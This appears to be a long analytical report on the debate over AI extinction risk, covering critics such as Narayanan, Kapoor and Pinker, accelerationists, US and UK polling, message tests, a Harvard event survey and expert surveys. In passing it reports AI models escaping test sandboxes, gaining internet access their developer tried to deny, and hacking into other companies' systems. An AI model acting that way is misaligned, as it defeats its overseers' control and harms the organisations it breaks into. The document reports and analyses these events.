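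But people can oppose extinction without accepting that view. The evangelical leaders and trade unions who endorsed a prohibition on superintelligence in 2026 would reject nearly everything on Gebru and Torres's list. The acronym also covers both those who want to build superintelligence soon and Yudkowsky, who wants to stop them. It is therefore more useful for explaining where the AI companies came from than for predicting what someone thinks governments should do. Torres is now founding an institute to oppose TESCREAL, and hopes to turn newly elected progressives in Congress against the effort to build a "Digital God", which MIRI would also oppose.

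### AI as normal technology

In April 2025, the month the "AI 2027" scenario was published, the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor published an essay called "AI as Normal Technology". By "normal" they meant that AI is a tool people can and should keep under control, without either a ban or a breakthrough in alignment. They did not mean that AI is trivial, and they compared it to electricity and the Industrial Revolution.

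Narayanan and Kapoor separate inventing a method, building useful products from it, and getting people to adopt them, and they argue that each stage can only go so fast. Factory owners took decades to gain much from electricity because they first had to redesign their buildings and retrain their workers. Narayanan and Kapoor expect hospitals and banks to be just as slow to hand important decisions to AI, and they expect regulators to insist on slow adoption where mistakes kill people. They therefore think AI will transform the economy over decades, which would leave time to correct errors.

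They also distinguish what a system can do from the power that people give it. In their view, many warnings rest on an unstated assumption that a highly capable system will also have access to money, weapons and networks. Engineers can withhold that access in many ways, such as audits, monitoring and circuit breakers that shut a system off. Narayanan and Kapoor distrust proposals to restrict AI to a few approved developers, because these would concentrate power and leave everyone else with weaker defences. They would rather make society resilient, for instance by improving defences against hacking.

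This essay is the most complete alternative to the advocates' position, and the events of summer 2026 partly supported it and partly counted against it. According to Constantin (2026), in *‘I think he’s completely deluded’*, LeCun blamed the break-ins on leaky sandboxes, the sealed-off environments in which companies test their models. That explanation fits the essay well, because better containment is an ordinary engineering job. But slow adoption gave no protection, because the models that broke into Hugging Face were still being tested. OpenAI had also tried to deny its models internet access, and they found a way to get it.

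Calling such failures human error does not help much. Swoboda and colleagues point out that if every failure to control a machine counts as somebody's mistake, then it is trivially true that avoiding mistakes would prevent disaster, and we learn nothing about how to avoid them. The former Google chief Eric Schmidt suggested in 2016 that people would surely notice a murderous AI and switch it off. That does not help much either, because OpenAI failed to notice the problem in its own case.

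The argument that adoption will be slow also overlooks AI companies, the case that matters most to the advocates. A hospital may take twenty years to change how it works, but an AI company can start using its own model the day training ends. Good's feedback loop requires adoption only inside such companies, and Singal reports that a large and growing share of programmers already spend their time supervising AI agents instead of writing code. Narayanan and Kapoor may still be right that the loop's results will reach the rest of the economy slowly.

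### Pinker's essay

Steven Pinker's objections are older and broader. In a 2023 statement reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *Steven Pinker on existential risk* (2023), he complained that people who worry about AI pile up "one dubious assumption after another". On 20 September 2026 the blogger Scott Alexander, a co-author of "AI 2027", challenged him to a public debate. Pinker declined, arguing that debates reward clever insults rather than truth. In *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander* (2026), he called most of the doom scenarios "preposterous", beginning with the paperclip maximiser, an imaginary AI that turns people into raw material because its only goal is to make paperclips.

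Pinker returned to the subject on 23 November in a much longer essay, *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (Pinker, 2026). It opens with the unhappy ending of "AI 2027", in which an AI releases biological weapons and then hunts down the survivors with drones. Pinker notes that Alexander puts the chance of extinction from AI between one in five and one in three, and that the forecasters' most likely year, 2027, was about six weeks away. The remark about timing is a little unfair, because 2027 is when the scenario's fictional company automates its research, and the killing in the passage he quotes happens in mid-2030.

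Pinker's best line, as reported in the satirical scorecard *Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl* (Robbins, 2026), is that percentage estimates of the risk are "moods with decimal points". There are no past superintelligences from which to calculate a rate, and Alexander's own range is wide. But anyone deciding whether to build superintelligence has to act on some estimate, even an unwritten one, and someone who thinks a ban is absurd is implicitly using a low estimate.

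Pinker begins his main argument, as Kevin Kelly did in 2017, by denying that intelligence is a single quantity in which a machine could overtake people. He adds that any intelligent system can learn about the world only by observation and experiment.

In *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, Alexander answered that GPT-6 is plainly more intelligent than GPT-3, whatever the right definition of intelligence is. He cited research in which a single factor explained about 80% of the variation in AI models' scores on tests as different as grammar, trivia and programming. He also recalled a 2017 joke paper that "proved" no machine could be bigger than a human, since some people are tall and others are fat, even though a cruise ship is bigger than a person.

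Alexander then went through Pinker's record. When they argued in 2022 about GPT-3's failure at sums such as two trophies plus one, Alexander thought later models would overcome it and Pinker guessed they would not. In 2023 Pinker doubted that the models would improve exponentially. GPT-4 could do the trophy sum, and by the autumn of 2026 a model inside OpenAI had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations for flowing liquids. According to *哈佛大学心理学家*, from the Chinese news site IT之家, Pinker has since admitted that he underestimated what language models would be able to do and how recklessly companies would release them.

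LeCun has qualified his claims more carefully. In Seoul on 12 October he called an AI takeover science fiction and said that today's AI only repeats what people already know, except in mathematics and software (박 2026, *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박*). The next month Levent Alpöge and Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, a problem open since 1859. Zvi reports in *AI #196* that Anthropic later used Claude to shorten the computer-checked proof from 17.4 million lines to 76,000. The proof falls within LeCun's exception, but AI research consists mostly of mathematics and software, so the exception covers nearly everything that Good's argument requires.

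These results refute the claim that language models can only repeat their training data. They do less to weaken the second half of Pinker's argument, because a proof doesn't require experiments. A computer can check each step immediately, so a model can make thousands of attempts. Testing a new drug on patients takes years, and greater intelligence would not obviously remove that wait. Progress is also still uneven. Zvi, who is himself alarmed about superintelligence, said in the same issue that AI remains remarkably bad at writing.

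But Pinker's point about experiments is more reassuring about AI's benefits than about its dangers. Hacking, like mathematics, quickly shows whether an attempt has worked, and the models got into other companies' systems by hacking.

Pinker is also calm because AI depends on chips and electricity that people supply. Alexander expects people to hand over control of these because it will be profitable. Pinker's older advice on a malevolent, tamper-proof computer was "don't build one". Swoboda and colleagues quote this as an argument against worrying, but it is also what the advocates demand. Despite the insults, the two sides agree on some remedies. Pinker takes bioterrorism, cyberattacks and unrestrained AI agents seriously, and he wants independent oversight, legal liability and human control. FLI asked for much of this in its pause letter.

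### The accelerationists

Effective accelerationism, a movement whose name mocks effective altruism, spread on social media from 2022. Its supporters reject the advocates' case entirely and call their opponents "doomers" and "decels". RealClearBooks' *Against Safetyism* (2023) took a similar line in the weeks after the pause letter, mocking the "hyperbolic" reaction to ChatGPT and calling the paperclip maximiser extreme science fiction. The most quoted statement of the view is Andreessen's "Techno-Optimist Manifesto", published that October, which names existential risk among the ideas that have demoralised society. He argued that slowing AI will lead to deaths, and that allowing deaths that a blocked AI would have prevented is "a form of murder".

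Andreessen's rhetoric contains a serious point that the advocates sometimes neglect. If AI can help to cure diseases, people will die during each year of delay who would otherwise have lived. But contrary to what Andreessen assumes, even a small reduction in the risk of extinction could outweigh those deaths. Suppose that a one-year pause delayed treatments that would have saved a million people. With about eight billion people alive, the pause would still save more lives than were lost, on average, if it cut the chance of extinction by more than one in 8,000. Somebody who thinks the risk is far smaller than that can reject the pause. Most people who have thought about it, including many who find Yudkowsky absurd, would not be confident that the risk is so small.

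The accelerationists have a stronger argument when they doubt that a pause by American companies alone would reduce the risk at all. MIRI shares that doubt, which is why it wants a treaty.

In a May 2026 essay that Shapira lists, the writer Robert Wright accused the pro-AI lobby of smearing Bernie Sanders and Max Tegmark as stooges of China. Sanders later brought Chinese and American computer scientists together to warn about AI, which people who think a pause is useless without China should presumably welcome.

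## What polls and experiments show about public opinion

In late September 2026, 73% of American adults said they were concerned that AI might threaten human survival, according to Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Four months earlier, only 6% of voters had named AI as one of their two most important issues, according to Jain's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026), published in the magazine The Argument. Both can be true, because people may worry about something when a pollster raises it but rarely think about it otherwise. Polls can therefore be cited selectively to argue either that the advocates have won over the public or that they have failed to.

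Most of the polling is American. YouGov, which surveys members of its online panels, has asked about extinction since April 2023. The Future of Life Institute (FLI) has commissioned polls, including Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), and several news organisations ran polls after the break-ins and resignations of 2026. In the table, "campaign" marks a poll that an advocacy group paid for. Words in quotation marks are the pollster's own, and the rest is paraphrase.

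| Date | Who paid and who polled | Sample (US) | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2023 | YouGov | 20,810 adults | How concerned, "if at all", about "the possibility that AI will cause the end of the human race on Earth" | 46% very or somewhat concerned |
| July 2023 | Campaign: AI Policy Institute, with YouGov | 1,001 voters | Whether "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", like pandemics and nuclear war | 70% agree |
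| Sept–Oct 2025 | Campaign: FLI, with Bryson Gillette | 2,000 adults | Whether anyone should develop superintelligence before scientists agree that it is safe and controllable | 64% say no |
| February 2026 | Campaign: FLI | 1,004 likely voters | Choice between opposing statements on prohibiting superintelligence until it is proven safe | 69% for prohibition |
| May–June 2026 | The Argument | 3,008 registered voters | How likely humanity is to go extinct because of AI | 27% likely |
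| Early Sept 2026 | Data for Progress, a progressive think tank | More than 1,300 likely voters | Whether to pause advanced AI for a time and ban superintelligence permanently | 68% support, 25% oppose |
| 13–15 Sept 2026 | Politico, with Public First | 2,064 adults | How great the risk is that AI will destroy humanity | 17% almost certain, 20% significant, 26% moderate |
| 17–20 Sept 2026 | Reuters, with Ipsos | 1,277 adults | Whether slowing AI development would be good or bad | 55% good, 13% bad |
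| 24–27 Sept 2026 | Quinnipiac University | 1,202 adults | How concerned that future AI systems could "potentially threaten human survival" | 73% very or somewhat concerned |
| October 2026 | Associated Press, with NORC | Adults | Whether AI is developing too fast, too slowly or about right | 64% too fast |

### One question, asked repeatedly

These polls cannot be read as a trend because their questions differ. Measuring a change in opinion requires repeating the same question, and Our World in Data notes that long series of this kind are rare for AI.

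The most useful poll question is one YouGov has asked repeatedly, about how concerned people are that AI could end the human race. The share of adults who were very or somewhat concerned was 46% when YouGov first asked in 2023 and 43% that November (YouGov, 2023). It was 36% at the end of 2024, according to MarketingProfs, then 37% in March 2025 and 43% in June (YouGov, 2025).

YouGov first asked the question days after FLI's pause letter and Yudkowsky's article in TIME, and about three weeks after the release of GPT-4. Without an earlier YouGov figure, nobody can tell how much any of these had raised concern. Concern fell by ten points over the next 20 months, during which the Center for AI Safety published its statement on extinction and 28 countries signed the Bletchley declaration. With samples of about 1,100 people, a change of up to four points can easily be chance, but a ten-point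 fall is too large for that. If the letters of 2023 frightened people, the effect had mostly faded by the end of 2024, or something else had outweighed it. People may have got used to chatbots.

Concern rose again in the spring of 2025, when the scenario "AI 2027" came out. But the share of Americans who expected AI to be bad for society also rose, from 34% in December 2024 to 47% in June 2025. That looks like a general decline in opinion of AI, and very few of the people whose opinion fell can have read the scenario.

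By September 2026 the answers had split along political lines. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that 42% of liberals and 45% of conservatives were concerned about this in 2023. Three years later, the figure had risen to 61% among liberals and was almost unchanged among conservatives, at 44%. Both groups had access to the same models and the same news about break-ins, so progress in AI cannot by itself explain why only liberals became more worried. Political cues probably contributed. Trump had dismissed the danger, Sanders had proposed a ban, and many liberals had come to distrust technology executives who got on well with Trump. The advocates had courted churches and conservative broadcasters for most of 2026, partly to avoid such a split.

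Other polls show partisan gaps of different sizes. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) found that 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans considered the risks "very serious". The gap was much smaller in Politico's poll, where 70% of Democrats and 61% of Republicans saw at least a moderate risk that AI will destroy humanity. The parties seem to differ more in how strongly they feel than in whether they see a danger.

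Britain has a longer polling series, which began before ChatGPT's release. YouGov had tracked opinion for six years when *There has been a 10pt increase* (2023) reported a sudden rise that year in the share of Britons who named AI as a top threat to human survival. YouGov linked the rise to both ChatGPT and the Center for AI Safety's statement, but the polling cannot separate the effect of ChatGPT from that of the warnings about AI.

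Quinnipiac has repeatedly asked whether AI will do more harm than good in people's daily lives. Bloomberg's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026) reports that 55% expected more harm in March 2026, up 11 points in a year. Over the same period, the share who thought AI would reduce the number of jobs rose from 56% to 70%, according to Quinnipiac University Poll (2026). In late September, after the break-ins, Jacob Coxon's resignation and the bill to ban superintelligence, 53% expected more harm than good in daily life. This pessimism therefore grew before the autumn's warnings and did not grow further after them. Reuters and Ipsos found that the share who thought AI was having a negative impact on society rose from 36% in August to 39% in September, but a three-point difference between samples of that size could be chance.

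### How wording moves the figures

YouGov ran both 2023 polls in the table. In one, 46% were concerned about extinction, and in the other, 70% wanted to make preventing it a global priority. Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, cite the second figure and note that the question repeats the Center for AI Safety's statement word for word. Part of the gap is reasonable, because someone who thinks extinction unlikely may still want governments to guard against it. But people also tend to agree with respectable-sounding statements in polls, and this one mentions pandemics and nuclear war, which nearly everyone wants to prevent. The result also depends on who is asked. When Harvard's undergraduate association put the same statement to 273 students in 2024, only about 40% agreed.

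The question about concern is also hard to interpret, because people may answer according to how likely they think an outcome is or how terrible it would be. A person who puts the chance of extinction at one in a thousand could truthfully say "very concerned". Quinnipiac's wording invites even more agreement than YouGov's, because Quinnipiac asks about systems that "could potentially" threaten survival, whereas YouGov asks about AI that "will" end the human race. This difference probably explains much of the gap between Quinnipiac's 73% and YouGov's figures, though a lot also happened between June 2025 and September 2026.

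Concern about AI shrinks when people have to compare it with other dangers. In April 2023 YouGov found that at least four other possible causes of extinction worried more Americans than AI did. In August 2025 it asked Americans to choose up to three causes "most likely to cause human extinction". According to YouGov's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), 55% chose nuclear war, 34% climate change and 26% a pandemic. In the Western countries where YouGov asked people to pick their top three, between 9% and 16% chose robots or AI. Most people therefore did not rank AI among the three likeliest causes, though they may still have thought it dangerous.

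In March 2026 YouGov varied its question, asking whether people were concerned that "a technology" would end the human race, and 41% said they were. This was slightly lower than the 43% who had worried about AI alone the previous June. It should have been at least as high, because AI is a technology and the broader question also covers people worried about nuclear bombs or engineered viruses. The most likely explanation is that people answer these questions quickly and react to the wording, without having settled on a view beforehand.

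Newspapers also choose which poll answers to combine in a headline. The figure in Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (2026) is the sum of three answers in Politico's poll, of which "moderate risk" was the most common. Interfax's *Американцы полагают, что ИИ может уничтожить человечество* gives the other answers: 15% thought the risk very small, 7% saw none and 15% did not know. An editor with other sympathies could have written, just as accurately, that only 37% saw a significant risk or worse, or that 48% thought the risk moderate at most.

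### Who pays, and support for a ban

Sponsors rarely need to falsify anything, because they can choose a question that suits them and publish the results they like. But the highest figure for concern about extinction in the table comes from a university, so public worry can't be dismissed as an invention of the advocates' pollsters.

Sponsorship matters more for the polls on banning superintelligence. All three in the table come from FLI or Data for Progress, and they found 64%, 69% and 68% support. In both FLI questions, the prohibition ends once the technology is safe, so people could agree without giving up anything they wanted. Data for Progress asked about the proposal by Sanders and Casar. According to Common Dreams' *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause*, the question combined a temporary pause on advanced AI with a permanent ban on superintelligence, so voters who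 liked only one had to accept or reject both. The poll also came out before the bill's sponsors published its prison sentences, which voters may like less. Still, 63% of Republicans supported the proposal, and Coxon's warning can have had little effect on the result, because the poll came out the day after he resigned.

Politico gave a reason for each side and found less enthusiasm for a pause. It asked whether companies should pause AI to reduce its risks or continue because of its benefits. The Blaze's *Most think AI could do this to humanity* (2026) reports that 48% chose the pause and 31% chose to continue. When Quinnipiac offered four options on the pace of development, 47% wanted companies to slow down and only 30% wanted them to stop developing powerful AI until someone could evaluate its safety. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) also found that Americans wanted to slow AI down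 but not stop it.

Slowing AI development is therefore popular regardless of who runs the poll. The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough* reports that more than four times as many people in the Reuters poll thought a slowdown would be good as thought it would be bad, although about a third were unsure or did not answer. The evidence that a majority supports a ban is weaker, because it depends on questions worded in a ban's favour. The two findings are compatible, since someone may want to ban superintelligence and only slow down other AI development. Pollsters would test support for a ban better by describing its drawbacks, including the loss of some medical benefits and the risk that China goes ahead, and then asking whether people still support it.

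### Worry without urgency

The advocates want politicians to act, and politicians pay most attention to issues that decide how people vote. Salience, or how high people rank an issue, therefore indicates the pressure politicians feel better than concern does.

In Jain's survey, 27% of voters thought humanity was likely to go extinct because of AI, and 25% thought so but did not put AI among their top two issues. That leaves about 2% who expected extinction and ranked AI in their top two, or roughly one in 14 of those who expected extinction, compared with roughly one in 18 of other voters. These percentages are too small and too rounded for a precise comparison, but expecting extinction seems to have made hardly any difference to how voters ranked AI.

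The title of the survey's write-up unfairly says that these voters "don't care". Someone may expect extinction in a hundred years and still vote on the price of food this year, or think that voting can't do anything about it. Many of these voters may also not have firmly believed it, since a person convinced that AI would probably kill everyone would be expected to mention it. Polls that offer extinction as one of several answers probably count many people who picked it because it sounded about right.

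The Seismic Foundation, which wants to mobilise the public on AI, found the same gap outside the United States. In June 2025 it surveyed about 2,000 people in each of five countries: the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Poland. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) reports that people ranked AI below war, climate change, mental health and unemployment as a problem. But when asked about particular effects, 60% were concerned about what AI would do to relationships and 57% about jobs. Around 60% also worried about losing control of AI, a figure the paper describes as steady across several polls. Only 31% were confident that AI would benefit humanity. Women and people with lower incomes were more worried than average.

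Trippenbach and colleagues conclude that most people see AI as one of several changes that are making life less secure, along with social media, bad jobs and leaders who do not listen, rather than as a separate problem. If that is right, polls that list AI as one issue among several will understate its importance, because some of the worry about AI will show up under unemployment or the cost of living.

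Google searches show a similar pattern. Trippenbach and colleagues found that searches for "AI extinction" stayed extremely low through the pause letter, the extinction statement and the Bletchley summit. Searches for "AI regulation" were near zero until late August 2025, when the press reported on the suicide of Adam Raine, a teenager who had confided in a chatbot. This is some evidence that one family's story did more than three years of warnings to make people curious about the law. But Trippenbach and colleagues acknowledge that search figures are volatile and respond to whatever is in the news. Worried people might also search for "Yudkowsky" or "will AI kill us", and people who learn about a letter from television have no need to search for it.

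By September 2026, 69% of respondents in the Reuters poll said they had followed reports that AI companies were calling for a slowdown. In October, most Americans agreed that AI was developing too fast, but few thought either party had an advantage in handling it, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026). That makes it hard for voters to act on this concern in an election.

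### Which warnings move people to act

Seismic also tested which messages would make people do something, such as sign a petition or contact a representative. On 20 and 21 October 2025, just before FLI released its call for a prohibition, 1,063 Americans judged 18 short messages. There were three messages on each of six themes:

- jobs
- children
- weapons of mass destruction
- inequality
- mental health
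- existential risk

The method is called maximum difference scaling. Each person answered 15 questions, each time picking the most and least compelling of four messages chosen at random from the full set. A person therefore saw each message about three times, alongside different ones each time. A message scores well if people often pick it as the most compelling and seldom as the least. This avoids the common problem of some people rating everything highly.

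Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children, which performed most consistently. Existential risk came last overall and was the worst or second-worst theme for most groups, though 18- to 24-year-olds ranked it fourth out of six.

The result is clear, but the method measures only relative strength. One theme would rank last even if all 18 messages were effective, so the test cannot show that messages about extinction have no effect. It also did not measure action, since participants did not have to sign or send anything. Three messages per theme is a small sample. One mental health message, about an AI therapist that made somebody doubt reality, was so unpopular that it lowered the average for its theme. Three better-written messages about extinction might have raised that theme a place or two.

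The paper's writers have an interest in the result. Two work for Seismic, one for the campaign agency Blue State and one for the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank, and the study supports the kind of campaign that Seismic wants to run. But they also accept that AI could cause human extinction, and they address readers who were themselves moved by that danger, so they had no obvious reason to want the advocates' main message to fail.

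They offer three psychological explanations: people avoid thoughts of death, underestimate exponential growth, and ignore dangers that they cannot connect with their own lives. They acknowledge having no direct experimental evidence that these explanations apply to AI. They recommend starting with everyday harms and using the anger these provoke to win audits, testing and liability rules that would also reduce the larger danger. They concede that such a campaign might stop at parental controls and chatbot warnings. FLI's work with Florida's governor on chatbot companions, which began a few months later, could lead to either outcome.

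Events in autumn 2026 support Seismic's reasoning better than its conclusion. Warnings of extinction got enormous attention, which the paper had given little reason to expect. In the Associated Press poll, about eight in ten adults said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many said the same of protecting workers. Jobs no longer had an obvious lead, although the poll let people rate both as important, whereas Seismic had made them choose. "Human control" is also a gentler phrase than "extinction". The change fits the paper's argument that people judge a danger by how easily they can think of an example. There was no good example of an AI escaping its makers in 2025, but a year later there were several, and researchers who had built such systems were resigning over them.

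Everyday issues still dominated the election campaign, though. Even in Quinnipiac's poll, 52% were more concerned about people using AI to do harm, and 33% about AI acting on its own. Seismic could measure how much has changed by testing the same 18 messages again.

### An hour at Harvard

The advocates have one direct measurement of how their argument affects an audience, which comes from a public event at Harvard on 11 March 2026 about the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Nate Soares, MIRI's president, spoke for about 13 minutes. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at the university, then questioned him for about 35 minutes, raising objections he had collected beforehand, such as whether models trained on human writing might understand human values better than the advocates expect. The audience then asked questions for another 13 minutes.

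People answered the same anonymous survey before and after the event. The main question asked how likely AI was to cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment if companies carried on largely unimpeded. Respondents chose one of seven probability ranges, and Kestin and Soares used the midpoint of each range to calculate averages. About 180 people attended, 129 completed the first survey, 113 completed the second, and 89 people's responses could be matched across both.

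Among those 89, the mean estimate rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Fifty-four people stayed in the same range, 29 went up and six went down. Agreement that reducing the risk should be a global priority rose from 93% to 96%, and strong agreement rose from 73% to 85%. People became somewhat more confident in their estimates. The change in the estimates depended heavily on how much people said they had already heard about the subject.

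| Earlier familiarity | People | Went up | Went down | Mean change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

The remaining person had heard nothing. None of the ten self-described experts raised their estimate, and two lowered it. Kestin and Soares suggest that experts may have been better able to appreciate the objections, but two people are far too few to support any explanation.

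The audience was not representative of the general public. People who came to an evening event in March about the risk that everyone may die were already interested in the subject, and half of them put the risk at around 50% or higher before Soares spoke. The event may have persuaded them because they were open to it, and it might not have persuaded people with no interest in the subject. Forty attendees also answered only the first survey. If unconvinced people were more likely to leave early or skip the second survey, the measured average rise is too large.

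Kestin and Soares had no control group of similar people who attended a different talk, or none, and answered the same questions an hour apart. Such a group would have helped mainly to rule out the effect of the survey itself, since little can have happened in the outside world in that hour. People who have just listened to a speaker for an hour can guess which answers he hopes for, and anonymity reduces the pressure to give those answers but doesn't remove it.

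The survey's middle ranges were 20 points wide, so a person who moved from 59% to 61% counted as having moved from 50% to 70%. The survey also asked about earlier familiarity only at the end, when people who had just learned a great deal might have underestimated how much they knew before. That would make newcomers appear more persuadable than they were.

Soares, who co-wrote both the book and the study, was the speaker, and Kestin had chaired the conversation, so both were assessing an event they had taken part in. They acknowledge most of these limits, and their figures are detailed enough for a sceptic to use. Given the results, a well-run event can probably move interested newcomers by several points for at least a few minutes. Hoes and Gilardi's experiments with news headlines are better evidence that the message can change minds, because they chose at random who read it. Neither study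 followed up with participants weeks later.

### How to test a campaign's effect

The simplest way to show that a campaign changed national opinion is to choose its audience at random. FLI ran its "Protect What's Human" advertisements in five states. It could instead have randomly selected half of several dozen local television markets and advertised only there. An independent pollster would ask people in all the markets the same questions before and after the campaign, and again two or three months later. If concern rose by five points where the advertisements ran and by three points elsewhere, the advertisements would account for about two points of the increase, and news about AI for the rest.

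Such a study would need about 10,000 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a two-point difference when opinion is evenly divided, and more if people in the same market tend to think alike. Ordinary polls of 1,000 or 2,000 people could miss an effect of that size. Interviewing the same people each time reduces the number needed, because their earlier answers help predict their later ones. If the two sets of answers correlate at 0.7, the number falls by about half. The survey should also include an open question about the country's most important problems, because a campaign could raise concern about an issue without making it more salient.

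The effect of an open letter is harder to test, because it can't be published in only half the country and the two halves compared. The best substitute is a survey that runs every day with the same wording. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) comes fairly close to such a baseline. It reports two surveys of a randomly sampled panel, with the same core questions in each. In the first, conducted in February and March, 42% of Americans expected AI to be bad for the country over the next decade and 17% expected it to be good. The second ended on 19 July, shortly before OpenAI admitted that its models had broken into another company's systems. A third survey would show whether opinion changed after that, but it could not separate the effects of the break-ins, the resignations, Sanders's bill and Trump's speeches.

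Even a very good experiment would miss some indirect influence. If an advertisement persuades a reporter whose articles then reach every market, concern will also rise in the markets that weren't shown the advertisement, and the measured difference will understate the advertisement's effect. Comparing countries where the press covered the warnings more or less heavily could capture some of this influence.

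## What surveys show about expert opinion

In 1972 the computer scientist Donald Michie polled 67 British and American colleagues who worked on or close to AI. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) reports that, of those who answered a question about machines eventually taking over human affairs, about half called the risk negligible and most of the rest called it substantial. No organisation was campaigning on the subject then, so concern among researchers today does not show that advocates caused it. Nobody has built a superintelligence, so even experts can only make informed guesses about one.

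### Bostrom's survey and Etzioni's

Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom, both at the Future of Humanity Institute, ran a survey between November 2012 and May 2013. They asked respondents to assume that machines would one day carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical person, and then to assign probabilities totalling 100% to five long-run outcomes for humanity, the worst of which was "extremely bad (existential catastrophe)".

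| Group invited | Replies | Mean chance of existential catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Participants in a conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 43 of 88 | 18% |
| Participants in conferences on artificial general intelligence | 72 of 111 | 24% |
| Members of the Greek AI association | 26 of about 250 | 6% |
| The 100 most-cited living authors in AI | 29 of 100 | 8% |

The mean for all 170 replies was 18%. But two-thirds of the replies came from the first two groups, who had attended conferences that Müller and Bostrom organised or hosted and were much more pessimistic than the others. The most-cited authors had the best claim to speak for the field, but only 29 of them replied.

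The invitation also said that the results would appear in Bostrom's forthcoming book, whose subtitle included the word "Dangers". The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, a critic of AI, refused to answer what he called "such a biased questionnaire". To find out whether others who had refused agreed with him, Müller and Bostrom wrote personally to 28 of them and got three more replies. Those three did not expect human-level AI to arrive unusually late, but their answers are weak evidence of what people who refused twice believed.

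Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for AI in Seattle, thought the survey gave a false picture of the field. In March 2016 he polled 193 distinguished members, or fellows, of the AI researchers' association AAAI, and 80 replied. He asked when they thought people would achieve superintelligence as Bostrom defined it. None of them expected it within 10 years, 7.5% expected it in 10 to 25 years, 67.5% in more than 25 years, and 25% never. Etzioni published the results in MIT Technology Review under a headline saying that experts did not think superintelligent AI was a threat to humanity.

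In a reply in the same magazine, Allan Dafoe, a political scientist, and Stuart Russell pointed out that Etzioni had asked when superintelligence would come, not whether it would be dangerous. Three-quarters of the fellows expected it eventually, and someone who expects it in 50 years may still worry about it. Etzioni's sample of senior researchers was better than Bostrom's, though, and his response rate of 41% was higher than in any of the larger surveys that followed.

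### The AI Impacts surveys

AI Impacts, a small research group led by Katja Grace, invited people who had recently published at leading AI conferences instead of choosing experts by hand. In 2016 it wrote to 1,634 authors, of whom 352 replied (21%). In 2022 it received 738 replies (about 17%). The 2023 survey, reported in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024), reached 18,459 working email addresses, offered $50 for taking part and received 2,778 replies (15%).

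The main question about extinction in the 2023 survey asked how likely it was that advances in AI would wipe out humanity or disempower it in a "similarly permanent and severe" way. The median of the 1,321 answers was 5%, but the mean was 16.2%. The median is the middle answer, so it stays the same whether the people above it say 10% or 90%, while a few high answers can raise the mean a lot.

Eleven invented answers show how a few high estimates can raise the mean well above the median: 0, 0, 1, 2, 5, 5, 10, 15, 20, 40 and 80%. The median is 5%, but the mean is 16.2% because the two highest answers contribute 120 of the 178 points in the total. In the real survey, nobody in the lower half answered more than 5%, so the upper half must have averaged at least 27%. The median therefore describes a typical researcher better, and the mean is higher because some researchers are very worried.

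Grace and colleagues gave each random group a different version of the question. They also asked everyone a more general question like Müller and Bostrom's, in which the probabilities had to add up to 100%.

| What people estimated in 2023 | Answers | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI advances cause extinction or similar disempowerment | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| Human inability to control AI causes it | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |
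| AI advances cause it within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |
| The long-run impact of AI is "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)" | 2,704 | 5% | 9% |

The median in the second row was twice the median in the first, as it had been in 2022. Logically it cannot be higher, because losing control of AI is only one way in which AI could cause extinction. The mention of control probably made respondents think of a particular story, so the outcome seemed more likely. The mean in the last row may be lower because respondents also had to assign probabilities to four other outcomes.

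The wording of survey questions affected the public debate. In March 2023 Yuval Noah Harari, Tristan Harris and Aza Raskin wrote in The New York Times that half of more than 700 surveyed researchers saw at least a 10% chance of extinction or similar disempowerment. The figure came from the 2022 question about inability to control AI, which 162 people answered. A random sample of that size is large enough to be informative, but the median answer to the plainer question in the same survey was 5%.

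Other answers in the 2023 survey suggest that researchers' forecasts should not carry much weight. Respondents gave AI a 50% chance of outperforming people at every task by 2047, but the same chance of being able to do every occupation only by 2116, even though occupations consist of tasks. They also expected AI to take 27 years to solve a famous open problem in mathematics, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, but a model inside OpenAI solved one within three years.

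The 2022 and 2023 surveys offer the most useful comparison for judging the advocates' influence. In the 14 months between them, OpenAI released ChatGPT and GPT-4, and the advocates published their two best-known letters. Researchers in the 2023 survey expected AI to beat people at every task 13 years sooner than those in the 2022 survey had. But their mean estimate of the chance of extinction rose only from 15.7% to 16.2%, and the share who gave at least a 10% chance to an "extremely bad" outcome fell from 48% to 38%. Researchers had evidently noticed the progress, but neither it nor the letters made them more worried on average.

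Their views on what to do did not match any campaign's position either. About 70% wanted society to give AI safety research a higher priority, and 54% thought alignment was a very important problem or among the most important in the field. But 38% thought faster progress would be better for humanity, slightly more than the 35% who preferred slower progress. The median respondent gave roughly even odds that Good's argument for an intelligence explosion was broadly correct, as in the 2016 and 2022 surveys.

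### The people who did not answer

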